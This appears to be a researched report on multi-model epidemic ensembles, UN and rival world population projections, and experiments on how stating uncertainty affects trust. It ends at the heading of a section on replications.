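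The better method depends on why the models differ. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) simulated an outbreak among 1,000 people with four models, two with permanent immunity and two in which immunity lasted 26 weeks on average. The year's total was 500 to 1,000 cases if the disease died out after one wave and 1,500 to 2,000 if it kept circulating. The pooled distribution had a hump in each range, while quantile averaging moved the second hump to between the two ranges, at 1,000 to 1,500 cases. The pool scored better for 84 per cent of simulated outcomes.

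For the height of the peak, however, quantile averaging scored better than the pool for 54 per cent of outcomes. The peak came before waning immunity could affect it, so the models differed there mainly in their transmission rates. When the true rate was the average of the models' rates, quantile averaging scored better for 71 per cent of outcomes. Quantile averaging therefore suits models that are noisy estimates of the same thing, while the pool is better for models that represent rival hypotheses.

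The hub's organisers thought their models were closer to rival hypotheses. From Round 4 they used a trimmed pool, which drops the models' highest and lowest probabilities at each value x and averages the rest. Suppose five models put the chance of 200 admissions or fewer at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 44 per cent. The plain pool gives 10 per cent, almost all of it from one model, and the trimmed pool gives 2 per cent. The models dropped can change from one value of x to the next, so trimming doesn't necessarily exclude any team entirely.

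Trimming protects the ensemble from a faulty model. It also reduces the influence of a lone model that is right, for instance because it includes a mechanism the others leave out. The rule cannot distinguish the two cases, so an assistant that trims should examine what it removed.

The best way to combine models also depends on the forecast horizon. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) reports that for short-range forecasts, a simple pool tends to produce intervals that are too wide, and a median of the models' quantiles has worked well. The trimmed pool did best for long-range COVID-19 projections because the individual models were more overconfident.

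### Separating wrong assumptions from wrong models

An ordinary score cannot show whether a projection missed because its assumptions were wrong or because the model was faulty, so Howerton and colleagues checked the assumptions first. The scenarios in the 14 published rounds varied along 28 axes, each representing an uncertain assumption. They had data to check 19 of these, and on 14 the observed value fell between the values the scenarios assumed. They could not check the assumptions about restrictions and masks because no data on compliance were specific enough.

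New variants caused more problems than badly chosen levels. A change of dominant variant invalidated the assumptions in 7 of the 14 rounds. The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unforeseen variant took over, with a median of 16 weeks and some rounds lasting 52. An assistant that ran a year-long COVID-19 scenario in 2021 should have warned that the second half would probably describe a variant that was no longer dominant.

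From Round 13 onwards, the organisers used one scenario axis for a hypothetical variant that escapes existing immunity, and they counted those rounds as valid throughout. The change was sensible, but they had no data to check the assumed immune escape, so part of the apparent improvement may exist only because nobody could show that these scenarios were wrong.

To judge the models, Howerton and colleagues selected what they call "plausible scenario-weeks". A scenario-week is one week of one scenario's projection. The selection had two stages:

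- They dropped every week after an unforeseen variant passed half of national infections. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
- In the remaining weeks they kept the scenario whose assumptions were closest to what later data showed. Where the data could not decide between two scenarios, they kept both with equal weight.

In Round 2, for example, two scenarios capped vaccination at 50 per cent of each priority group. Actual vaccination exceeded the cap, so the researchers discarded both scenarios. The whole procedure left 292 weeks in which errors should come mostly from the models.

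Choosing the scenarios afterwards can bias the result in the hub's favour, because the hub projects several scenarios and is scored on the one with the best assumptions, whereas a forecaster has to commit to one forecast. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that this may "tip the scales". The bias is smaller than it would be if they had picked the scenario with the best score instead of the best assumptions. But an official reading a projection in January cannot know which scenario will be scored or when a new variant will invalidate it, so the scores reflect information that no real reader had at the time.

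The evaluation also has a bias against the models. Even the closest of the four scenarios can differ noticeably from what happened, and part of that difference is then counted as model error. The researchers also did not check whether each scenario fitted each state. They suggest rerunning the models with the vaccination and variants that actually occurred, which would be a cleaner test.

The Hub's data indicate that its evaluation did not fully separate errors in the models from errors in the scenario assumptions. If it had, the plausible scenario-weeks should have had the best scores, but they did in only 24 of 42 combinations of round and outcome. In the other 18, the ensemble scored better under assumptions that were further from the truth, or when the evaluation included the weeks after a new variant had taken over, so some good scores were partly luck.

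### How well the projections did

The table shows the percentage of outcomes that fell inside the 95 per cent intervals in the plausible scenario-weeks.

| Outcome | Median individual model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40 | 79 |
| Hospital admissions | 42 | 80 |
| Deaths | 42 | 78 |

A typical model's 95 per cent intervals missed the outcome about 60 per cent of the time, instead of the expected 5 per cent, even though the evaluation excluded the weeks with the worst assumptions. This is the most important result for an AI science assistant, which will often run just one model. It should not present a 95 per cent interval from a single long-range epidemic model as having a 95 per cent chance of containing the outcome. It could give the interval and add that such intervals from individual models contained the outcome less than half the time in the hub's evaluation.

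The ensemble was much better, but observed values still fell outside its intervals about four times as often as they should have. It had the best weighted interval score (WIS) in 19 of the 42 combinations of round and outcome, more than any individual model, and ranked in the top three in 39. The trimmed pool also beat the plain pool and the quantile average. The plain pool is wider and would normally contain more of the observed values, so its worse score suggests that the penalty for the extra width outweighed the benefit of fewer misses.

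Howerton and colleagues also compared the ensemble with two alternatives. The first assumed that cases, admissions and deaths would stay at their current level, with a range based on past variation. The ensemble's WIS was lower (better) by 46 per cent for cases, 39 per cent for admissions and 58 per cent for deaths, although in the worst round for cases it was more than three times the alternative's. The second was the ensemble from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a sister project that predicts one to four weeks ahead. The scenario ensemble's WIS was 41 to 104 per cent higher than that of the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecasts. Officials planning five months ahead could not have had those forecasts, but for the next few weeks they should use a recent forecast instead of an old projection.

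The ensemble was weakest at predicting when an epidemic would grow. The researchers classed each week in each place as increasing, flat or decreasing by comparing it with two weeks earlier, with thresholds that put about a third of observations in each class. The ensemble's median classified 43 per cent of observations correctly. It identified only 24 per cent of increases, fewer than the third expected from random guessing. It projected a decrease for 23 per cent of the increases and a flat trend for the rest.

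How the hub combines models explains some of this. If two models project the same large wave, but one has it peaking in November and the other in January, the pool's median can be low in both months, and the combined curve looks flat. The 95th percentile detected 46 per cent of increases but also gave more false alarms. An assistant should therefore not infer the trend from an ensemble's median. It can instead report how many models contain a wave and the range of peak heights and dates.

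Weekly quantiles discard the link between one week and the next. *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* describes a round of the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub in which teams submitted about 100 complete simulated trajectories from each model. Each trajectory keeps the height and timing of a wave together, and an analyst can still pool all the trajectories into one distribution.

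Performance also varied greatly between phases of the pandemic. The projections for the Delta wave were the worst, although Delta's transmissibility fell within the range the scenarios covered. Howerton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: vaccine protection waned unexpectedly fast, Delta differed from earlier variants in ways other than transmissibility, and people changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer. Scenarios with only two axes could not cover all of these factors. The projections did still show that a resurgence was likely.

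The rounds for the first Omicron wave were among the best, and for cases and admissions they beat the four-week forecasts. The scenarios drew on early data from South Africa, and the projections covered only three months. The variant also escaped immunity so effectively that differences in immunity between places mattered less. A projection made before anyone had detected Omicron would have had none of these advantages.

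In Round 13, the scenarios specified how long immunity lasted on average and how low it could fall, but not the path of the decline. Some models were very sensitive to that path. The teams' results diverged, and the ensemble performed poorly. Two teams can follow the same specification and still model different things, so an assistant should list the choices it made that the specification didn't cover.

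The 1.8 million projections behind these findings provide much less evidence than that many independent projections would. They all cover one disease in one country. A variant that surprises the modellers in one state usually surprises them in the others at about the same time, so the evaluation is effectively based on 14 rounds and a few waves.

### Results from later seasons

Several later studies test the same ideas, mostly at shorter horizons, where data accumulate faster. The longest record comes from FluSight, an annual influenza forecasting challenge run by the CDC. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten seasons in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* and found that the CDC's ensemble ranked among the top forecasts in every season. No single type of model was consistently best. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, and this association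 was significant in four seasons.

In England, government and academic modellers combined their projections with equal weights and published them four to six weeks ahead, because accuracy fell sharply beyond six weeks. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2024) found that the combined projection was closer to the data than the individual models were while the epidemic was growing or declining. The combined projection's intervals were widest around the peaks.

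However, an ensemble does not always outperform its component models. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a German project that combined eight models of respiratory illness in the 2024/25 winter. The ensemble was among the best forecasts but, unlike in earlier projects, did not consistently outperform individual models. Many models also produced curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For severe infections, they turned down in late January, but the actual peak came in mid-February. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) found that an ensemble covering 26 European countries outperformed its component models in most countries and rounds over two winters, including 2024/25. The German result covers only one country and one season,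 so it is better evidence that the ensemble's advantage is unreliable in any particular case than that it has disappeared.

An official may still prefer the ensemble, since nobody knows in advance which model will be best. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) found in *The influence of ensemble size and composition* that choosing the models that had done best over the previous four weeks gave no consistent improvement over a plain median of all the models.

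Long-range projections have a more mixed recent record. Each August, CDC publishes an outlook for the coming respiratory season that includes results from its own COVID-19 scenario model. In its 2025-26 outlook, CDC said that combined peak hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) would likely be within 20 per cent of the previous season's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports 16.6 admissions per 100,000 people in the peak week, which is within that range and 15 per cent below the previous season's 19.5.

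The outlook was wrong about COVID-19 itself. It predicted a peak similar to or higher than the previous season's 4.2 admissions per 100,000, but the actual peak was 2.0. This error barely affected the combined figure because influenza alone reached 13.3. A fall of 2.2 in the COVID-19 peak is too small to change a total of 19.5 by 20 per cent. An assistant that reported only that the combined forecast was correct would mislead anyone planning COVID-19 vaccination or treatment.

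CDC's two scenarios differed in whether a variant with moderate immune escape emerged. They were useful for predicting when COVID-19 would peak, with a median date about a week after the actual peak, but they overestimated its height. No such variant had become common by May 2026, which could explain an overestimate in the scenario that assumed one, but not in the other. CDC's other possible explanations include immunity from a large summer wave, milder disease and less complete reporting by hospitals.

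The summer wave is an especially interesting candidate explanation because CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* gave a similar one for the previous winter's peak, which matched the lower of that year's scenarios. In 2025 the summer wave peaked in early September, after CDC had published the outlook. If summer waves are the cause, the size of the current summer wave would make a better scenario axis than some of the alternatives, or CDC could update the projection in the autumn.

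Bi, Bandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024*, describe a similar pattern in an earlier season. Their projections for combined admissions ranged from a 31 per cent decrease to a 55 per cent increase. The projections captured the combined peak but not the multiple waves of COVID-19.

### When agreement between models misleads

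Averaging works because errors in different directions cancel out. Errors that the models share do not. If each of N models has a typical error of 1, and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is:

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
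| 40 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the average of forty models is slightly less accurate than the average of two independent ones, which would have an error of 0.71. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Ecosystem Modeling* shows the same effect in simulations, where adding models reduced the error less as their dependence increased.

Epidemic models are not independent of one another. Most of the 13 models in the Scenario Modeling Hub had SEIR-like compartments, and the teams fitted them to the same national data sources. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) argues that ensembles of disease forecasts often have highly correlated errors because their models share methods and data. From April 2020 to November 2021, the short-range US COVID-19 ensemble was only 1 per cent more accurate than the best single model, despite having dozens of contributors. The comparison is a little harsh because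 the best model could be identified only afterwards, but one would expect a larger gain from dozens of independent forecasts.

Becker and colleagues offer some evidence against the importance of diversity. They built ensembles of every possible size from European COVID-19 forecasts for five countries. Most of the gain came from the first three or four models, which is consistent with the formula for correlated errors. Mixing different types of model gave no clear benefit over using one type, but this result is harder to interpret because a statistical model and a compartment model can still share the same faulty data. The researchers also note that their collection contained no near-identical models, so they could not test the case that causes most concern.

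*A Cluster-Aggregate-Pool (CAP) Ensemble Algorithm for Improved Forecast Performance of influenza-like illness* (2024) demonstrates that near-copies of a model can make an ensemble look more certain than it should. In the earlier example, suppose three of the four models are versions of the same model and give 100 to 200 admissions, while the fourth gives 400 to 600. A plain pool leaves the fourth model a quarter of the probability. The trimmed pool removes it completely, because the fourth model has the lowest cumulative probability at every value and is therefore dropped along with one of the copies. The resulting interval is 100 to 200, which doesn't show that the models disagreed.

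One remedy is to group similar models and let each group contribute a single forecast. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) suggested this for the US Forecast Hub, whose methods did not directly account for similar models. The cluster algorithm implements this idea. With only four to nine models, the grouping would depend heavily on judgement.

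Combining models cannot correct an error that all of them share. The simulation by Howerton and colleagues included a case in which immunity was permanent in all four models. Nobody could catch the disease twice, so no model could produce more than 1,000 cases in a population of 1,000. If immunity waned and the disease kept circulating, the true total would be 1,500 to 2,000. Neither method of combining the models could have included that total, since both only average the models' projections.

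The spread between models is therefore a poor measure of how much is unknown. It is too small if the models share an error, and it can be too large if one team has misread the specification or made a coding mistake. The models' intervals may also include different sources of uncertainty, in which case their average has no clear meaning. *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R*, which draws lessons from the UK's pandemic modelling, recommends checking whether each team's interval reflects uncertainty in the data, the parameters or the model's structure.

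Systems such as Google's ERA now write forecasting software, so an AI science assistant could easily produce its own ensemble. Models that one AI system writes from the same data and literature probably share more errors than models from nine separate teams, so their agreement would be weaker evidence. An assistant that reports such agreement should list the data and assumptions the models share, and run at least one model without the most doubtful of them. For example, the finding that six models project admissions below 5,000 is much weaker if all six assume that immunity lasts.

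## World population to 2100: intervals that depend on one model of fertility

World population projections are even harder to check than a year-long epidemic scenario, because most people who use a figure for 2100 will die before it can be checked. Most governments, economists and climate modellers take their figures from the United Nations, whose range for 2100 comes from one statistical model of how many children women will have. Researchers who model fertility differently have published central projections below that range.

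### Advancing a population by one year

Demographers use the cohort-component method, in which a cohort is everybody born in the same year. The computer stores a country's population by age and sex and repeats three steps for each year:

- Survive each age group. The number of people aged 41 next year is the number aged 40 now, multiplied by the share of 40-year-olds who survive the year.
- Add births. For every age from 15 to 49, multiply the number of women by the fertility rate at that age, then add up the results. A million 30-year-old women with a rate of 0.1 have 100,000 babies.
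- Add net migration, which is immigrants minus emigrants at each age.

The UN uses the cohort-component method for 237 countries and areas, starting from a base population in January 1950, according to the UN Population Division's *Methodology of the United Nations population estimates and projections* (2024). Its main rivals use the same method, so their projections differ because they use different fertility, mortality and migration rates.

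The total fertility rate, usually just called fertility, is the sum of the fertility rates at all ages. Kearney and Levine (2022) describe it as a simulated measure of how many children a woman would have if she lived through all her childbearing years at this year's rates. In a rich country, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself, because slightly more boys than girls are born and a few girls die before they can have children. The replacement level is higher where more children die.

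### Why fertility governs the long run

Migration does not directly change the world total, and longer lives raise it only modestly. If the number of births a year stays constant, the population eventually equals annual births multiplied by life expectancy. The UN expects life expectancy to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to about 77.4 in 2054, which would make such a population about 6 per cent larger.

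Each generation is roughly the size of the previous one multiplied by fertility and divided by 2.1, so the effect of fertility compounds over generations. The table starts with a generation of 100 people and keeps fertility constant.

| Children per woman | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.8 | 86 | 73 | 63 |
| 1.5 | 71 | 51 | 36 |
| 1.3 | 62 | 38 | 24 |

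A generation takes about 30 years. If women have 1.3 children on average instead of 1.8, the third generation is less than half as large as it would be at 1.8. The UN's low variant assumes the same difference, half a child fewer per woman than its medium projection, according to *Methodology*, a page on a population-clock website.

Projections for the first few decades are much less sensitive to assumptions about fertility. Many countries have young populations, which can keep growing as large generations reach childbearing age, even if each woman has fewer children. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* attributes 79 per cent of projected growth to 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to this momentum. The total for 2100 depends heavily on how many children are born to women who have not yet been born themselves.

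### How the UN models decline and recovery

The UN's fertility model has one rule for countries where fertility is falling from a high level and another for countries where that decline has ended. During the decline:

next year's fertility = f − d(f) + a random term

Here f is this year's fertility and d(f) is the expected fall, which depends on f. The fall is small when fertility is high, largest in the middle of the decline, and small again when fertility is low. After the decline:

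next year's fertility = μ + ρ × (f − μ) + a random term

Here μ is the country's long-term mean and ρ is a number between 0 and 1, so fertility tends to move back towards μ. Suppose a country has a fertility of 1.0, μ is 1.6 and ρ is 0.97. The expected gap halves about every 23 years, so expected fertility rises to 1.3 after 23 years and 1.45 after 46. These values are only illustrative, but the rule always produces an expected recovery in a country that starts well below its mean.

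A country that has only recently reached low fertility has little history from which to estimate μ. The UN uses a Bayesian hierarchical model, in which each country has its own parameters, estimated partly from other countries' data. *A Bayesian Projection of the Total Fertility Rate of Puerto Rico* (2023) calls this "borrowing strength" and proposes an alternative for Puerto Rico that borrows only from other countries with low fertility. Both choices are defensible, so the long-term projection for a place like South Korea depends on which countries a demographer considers comparable.

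The UN then simulates several thousand possible paths for fertility, mortality and migration. Its medium projection uses the means of these paths, and the middle 95 per cent of the simulated populations gives the 95 per cent prediction interval. The Population Division urges readers to look at the intervals as well as the medium. The intervals include chance and uncertainty about the model's parameters, including μ. But every path follows the same two rules, so the intervals do not include uncertainty about those rules.

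### The 2024 projections

In the 2024 edition, the UN projects that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall slightly, to 10.2 billion in 2100. It puts the probability of a peak this century at 80 per cent. The medium path is almost flat after the peak, so if fertility were slightly higher than projected, the peak would move beyond 2100.

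A decade earlier, the UN had put that probability at about 30 per cent. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sometimes has to make a change that large, so it is not necessarily an admission of error. If such a forecaster gives an event a 30 per cent chance, the probability will later reach 80 per cent in at most 37.5 per cent of cases. The event would occur in at least 80 per cent of those cases, so a larger share would push its overall frequency above 30 per cent (0.8 × 37.5 = 30).

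Repeated revisions in the same direction are more worrying. The UN now expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade earlier, which implies an earlier figure of about 10.9 billion. It attributes the change to unexpectedly fast fertility declines in some of the most populous countries. *New UN population projections* (Nater, 2024) reports that the projected peak moved from 10.4 billion in 2086 to 10.3 billion in 2084 between the 2022 and 2024 editions, partly because of lower fertility in China.

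Gerland (2025), who leads the UN team, describes the projections as a biennial update, but in October 2026 the UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its latest. That edition's estimates of the past stop at the start of 2024. An AI science assistant that quotes the 10.3 billion should name the edition, because a change of edition can greatly change results based on the projections. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026) ran an economic model first with the UN's 2017 projections and then with those from 2024. China's share of world output in 2100 fell from 25.6 to 14.9 per cent, while the United States' rose from 11.2 to 14.4 per cent. China's projected economy therefore went from more than twice the size of America's to only slightly larger.

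### Two lower projections

In 2020 Vollset and colleagues at IHME, the institute behind the COVID-19 death forecasts, published a rival to the UN's population projection in *The Lancet*. They modelled the number of children women have by the end of their childbearing years, using women's education and access to contraception as the main predictors. In their model, fertility falls further than in the UN's as both spread, and the population peaks at 9.7 billion in 2064, according to the news report *World Population Could Peak Decades Ahead of U.N. Forecast, Study Asserts*.

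Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect an even earlier peak. They circulated the paper in August 2026, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued it as a working paper in September. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports their central projection as a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, followed by a decline that starts slowly and then accelerates.

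The table also includes a 2023 projection from the Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent intervals from the UN's report, as quoted in endtropy's *UN World Population Prospects 2024 Summary of Results*.

| Projection | Peak | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| UN, 2024 | 10.3 billion, mid-2080s | 10.2 billion (9.0 to 11.4) |
| Wittgenstein Centre, 2023 | | 9.9 billion |
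| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 billion, 2064 | 8.8 billion (6.8 to 11.8) |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | about 9 billion, about 2056 | below 9 billion |

The UN's central figure of 10.2 billion is well inside IHME's interval, but IHME's central figure of 8.8 billion is 0.2 billion below the bottom of the UN's interval. If the UN's distribution is roughly bell-shaped, its standard deviation is about 0.6 billion, which implies about a 1 per cent chance of a population of 8.8 billion or less. The two projections could therefore seem compatible to someone who read only IHME's interval, but not to someone who read only the UN's.

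Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's path also ends below the UN's interval, because it peaks at about 9.0 billion in 2056 and then declines. It ends inside IHME's interval unless that decline averages more than about 0.64 per cent a year. The Wittgenstein figure is inside both intervals.

The UN publishes a path much like the lowest one. Its low variant assumes about half a child fewer per woman than the medium variant, and the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) gives 8.9 billion as the low end of the projections for 2050. But the low variant is a scenario with no stated probability, and by 2100 it falls far below the 95 per cent interval because it lowers fertility in every country at once. In the probabilistic projections, fertility is higher than expected in some countries and lower in others, so part of the error cancels out. The width of the world interval therefore depends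 on how strongly the model correlates countries' errors, much as the accuracy of an ensemble depends on how many errors its models share.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick split fertility in 236 countries since 1950 into a component common to all of them and trends specific to each. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the common component peaked in 1978, while 219 of the country-specific trends are negative and none is levelling off. These findings fit poorly with a UN-style model, which projects that declines will slow at low fertility and then partly reverse. But they do not show that the trends will continue, because a trend fitted to the past contains no information about when it will end.

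Their second argument is about current births. Aris reports that 37 countries recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. The UN must have projected about 17.7 million births for those countries, roughly an eighth of the world's total. If the same shortfall applied everywhere, the UN's estimate of world fertility would drop from 2.3 to about 2.1. But countries that publish birth counts quickly may not represent the rest, including much of sub-Saharan Africa. BioEdge's *What does the world's 'low-fertility' future look like?* (2026) describes another projection in *The Lancet* in which comparatively high fertility in sub-Saharan Africa keeps populations there growing throughout the century, even though more than 97 per cent of countries are below replacement by 2100.

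Some of the disagreement about the present comes from different definitions of replacement fertility. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think the world is probably already below replacement, which they put at about 2.20 globally, while the IMF projects that fertility will fall below 2.1 around 2050. If fertility fell in a straight line from the IMF's current figure of 2.24 to 2.1 in 2050, it would pass 2.20 in the early 2030s, so the choice of threshold would explain most of the apparent gap of about 25 years.

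The exact year in which world fertility falls below replacement is uncertain because the data are imprecise. In May 2024, Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren't Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* reported an estimate by Fernández-Villaverde that put world fertility at 2.1 to 2.2 births per woman in 2023, already below replacement. In 2026, he and Norrick wrote only that fertility was "likely" below replacement as of that year. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Are there enough babies?* notes that some regions produce much less reliable statistics than others.

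### Does low fertility recover?

The UN's post-decline rule allows fertility to stay below replacement, and the medium projection puts world fertility at about 1.8 births per woman in 2100. The dispute is about whether and when countries now near 1.0 will recover even part of the way to replacement.

Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, looked at how many children women had over their lives and found that wherever this number had fallen low, it had not rebounded. The UN models the annual total fertility rate, which can rise even when lifetime totals do not. If women who would have had a child at 28 wait until 30, births fall for a while and then return to normal, even though women have the same number of children. A model fitted to annual rates may treat the end of such a delay as a lasting recovery. Geruso and Spears add that policies to encourage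 births can change the annual rate a lot while barely changing lifetime totals.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also expect only a small rebound when women stop postponing births. In their conclusion, which Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*, they guess that fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps near 1.5 in northern Europe. They write "We do not know" about whether today's very low rates will recover. They conjecture that rates fell because modern society makes third children expensive and childlessness cheap. Marginal Revolution suggests that birth control may have contributed, with a lag. The cause matters because a decline driven by the spread of contraception should slow once nearly everyone has access, but one driven by the structure of modern life might not.

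Some also argue that the UN's long-term mean is too low. Kling's *Will population growth rebound?* quotes Jason Collins and Lionel Page, who replaced the constant mean with a model in which children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large or small families. People from large families then make up a growing share of each generation, and fertility rises. The mechanism is plausible, but fertility will rise only if the effect of inheritance outweighs the social changes pushing fertility down, and so far it hasn't in most countries.

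The timing of a recovery in fertility can be enough to move the 2100 figure out of the UN's interval. DOsinga's *The world this wiki*, a machine-written digest of articles from *The Economist*, gives a scenario in which current trends continue for ten more years before the UN's assumptions apply. The population peaks at 9.6 billion in 2065 and falls to 8.9 billion by 2100, just below the interval's lower end. The figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with how strongly the effects of fertility compound. *Long-term population projections* finds that the date when fertility starts to rise towards replacement would permanently affect the size of the eventual stable population. Without such a rise, the world's population would be above 2 billion for only about 400 years in total.

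An assistant can report with some confidence that the UN, IHME, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick all expect world population to peak before 2100. It has much less basis for giving a single figure for the peak's height or date, and it should state the assumption about fertility recovery that makes the projections differ.

### Past errors, and why totals hide them

Demographers have failed to predict both rises and falls in fertility. US fertility fell to little more than two children per woman in the 1930s, and forecasters in the 1940s generally expected low rates to persist or to return soon after the war. Instead, the baby boom followed. By 1957, fertility had risen to about 3.7, and annual births had grown from about 2.6 million in 1940 to 4.3 million. The more recent decline also surprised many. Kearney and Levine report that US fertility fell from 2.12 in 2007 to around 1.65 in 2020,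 and they call birth rates notoriously difficult to forecast.

The UN repeatedly expected South Korea's fertility to recover, but it fell from 0.92 births per woman in 2019 to 0.72 in 2023, a level at which each generation is about a third the size of the one before. It has since risen for two years, to around 0.8. The UN's rule predicts a rise, but this one could also be the end of a delay in births. The University of Pennsylvania's *Family of three* reports that Fernández-Villaverde began noticing in 2019 that the UN's figures for Latin America were higher than official birth statistics implied.

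Errors like these barely change the forecast of total population at first. South Korea had about 303,000 births in 2019 and 230,000 in 2023. A forecast that kept births at the 2019 level would have been 32 per cent too high for 2023, but the extra 73,000 babies would have added only 0.14 per cent to a population of about 52 million. Nearly everyone who will be alive next year is alive already, so a demographer can predict the total well even with a poor forecast of births. The error grows much larger about 30 years later, when the forecast also counts children born to people who never existed.

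Too many projected deaths can also offset too many projected births, so an accurate population total is weak evidence that the fertility forecast was right. In 1958 the UN projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was only about 3 per cent too high. An assistant that cites the UN's record on total population to support a projection for 2100 would still be using the wrong test. The UN's errors in births and fertility for each country are much more relevant.

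### The case for the UN's method

The baby boom is a good argument against models that simply extend the latest trend. Recent data supported forecasters in the 1940s who assumed that low fertility would last, but they were wrong for two decades. The UN's model instead uses the experience of many countries since 1950, including some where annual fertility rates recovered. Its critics need to explain why current declines are different, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick admit that they reached their explanation partly by elimination.

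In 2012 the statistician Adrian Raftery and his colleagues, who developed the method, also tested it on past data. They fitted the model to data for 1950 to 1990, predicted the following 20 years, and found it reasonably accurate and well calibrated. This is better evidence than a single world total because it covers many countries. However, 20 years is only about a quarter of the time from 2024 to 2100, and few countries had spent long at very low fertility by 1990. The test therefore supports the decline rule more than the recovery rule, which affects the result for 2100 more.

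Recent birth counts may be no more accurate than the UN's estimates, because some births are registered late or never. A later census can reveal children missing from the register. The UN reconciles registers, surveys and censuses so that births, deaths and migration are consistent with the counted population. This makes it slower to recognise a real fall in births but less likely to mistake missing registrations for one.

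The UN's model also produces fertility intervals for each country and year. Demographers can already compare the intervals for 2024 and 2025 with registered births in countries where registration is nearly complete. If far more than 2.5 per cent of outcomes fell below the 95 per cent intervals, across regions and for several years running, that would be strong evidence that the model's fertility projections are too high. The shortfall in 37 countries suggests that this may be happening, but it is measured against the medium projection, so it does not show how many countries fell outside their intervals.

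## Experiments on how readers respond to stated uncertainty

Manski speculated that budget analysts leave out uncertainty partly because they think politicians cannot cope with it. Psychologists have tested similar worries by showing people the same figure with and without its uncertainty. The results depend on what they measure, because a reader may trust a number less but still trust whoever produced it. A reader may also trust both without understanding how uncertain the number is or making a better decision with it. Some loss of trust in a number is desirable if it is uncertain.

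### Ranges, caveats and trust

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure with a verbal caveat that there was some uncertainty and it "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the caveat.

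The table gives the combined results of the four online experiments. Each effect is the difference from the group that saw no uncertainty, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.55 means that about 71 per cent of the people who saw no statement of uncertainty trusted the number more than the average person who read the caveat. For the range, the figure is 56 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

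The comparison is a little unfair because the verbal caveat contained less information than the numerical range. The range showed that the unemployment figure was accurate to within about 5 per cent, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" could describe a much larger error. Readers who trusted the number less after the caveat may have been reasonable to do so.

Small changes in format also affected trust. In the third experiment, reporting a fall in unemployment as "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not significantly reduce trust in the number. Giving only the range did, and so did writing "±99,000", although the ± format had no significant effect in the fourth experiment. The word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but only because readers did not notice any uncertainty. An AI science assistant that writes "an estimated 5,000 admissions" therefore tells most readers nothing about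 how uncertain the figure is.

In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues also halved or doubled the width of the range, with no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed to readers. They suggest that people could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow without more context. This is a serious problem for long-range projections, where the width is often the most important part of the result. An assistant could add context by writing, for example, that the top of the range is three times the bottom.

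The BBC experiment tested 1,531 readers of a real article that reported an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, by 0.19 standard deviations, but did not affect trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

### Replications and contrary results

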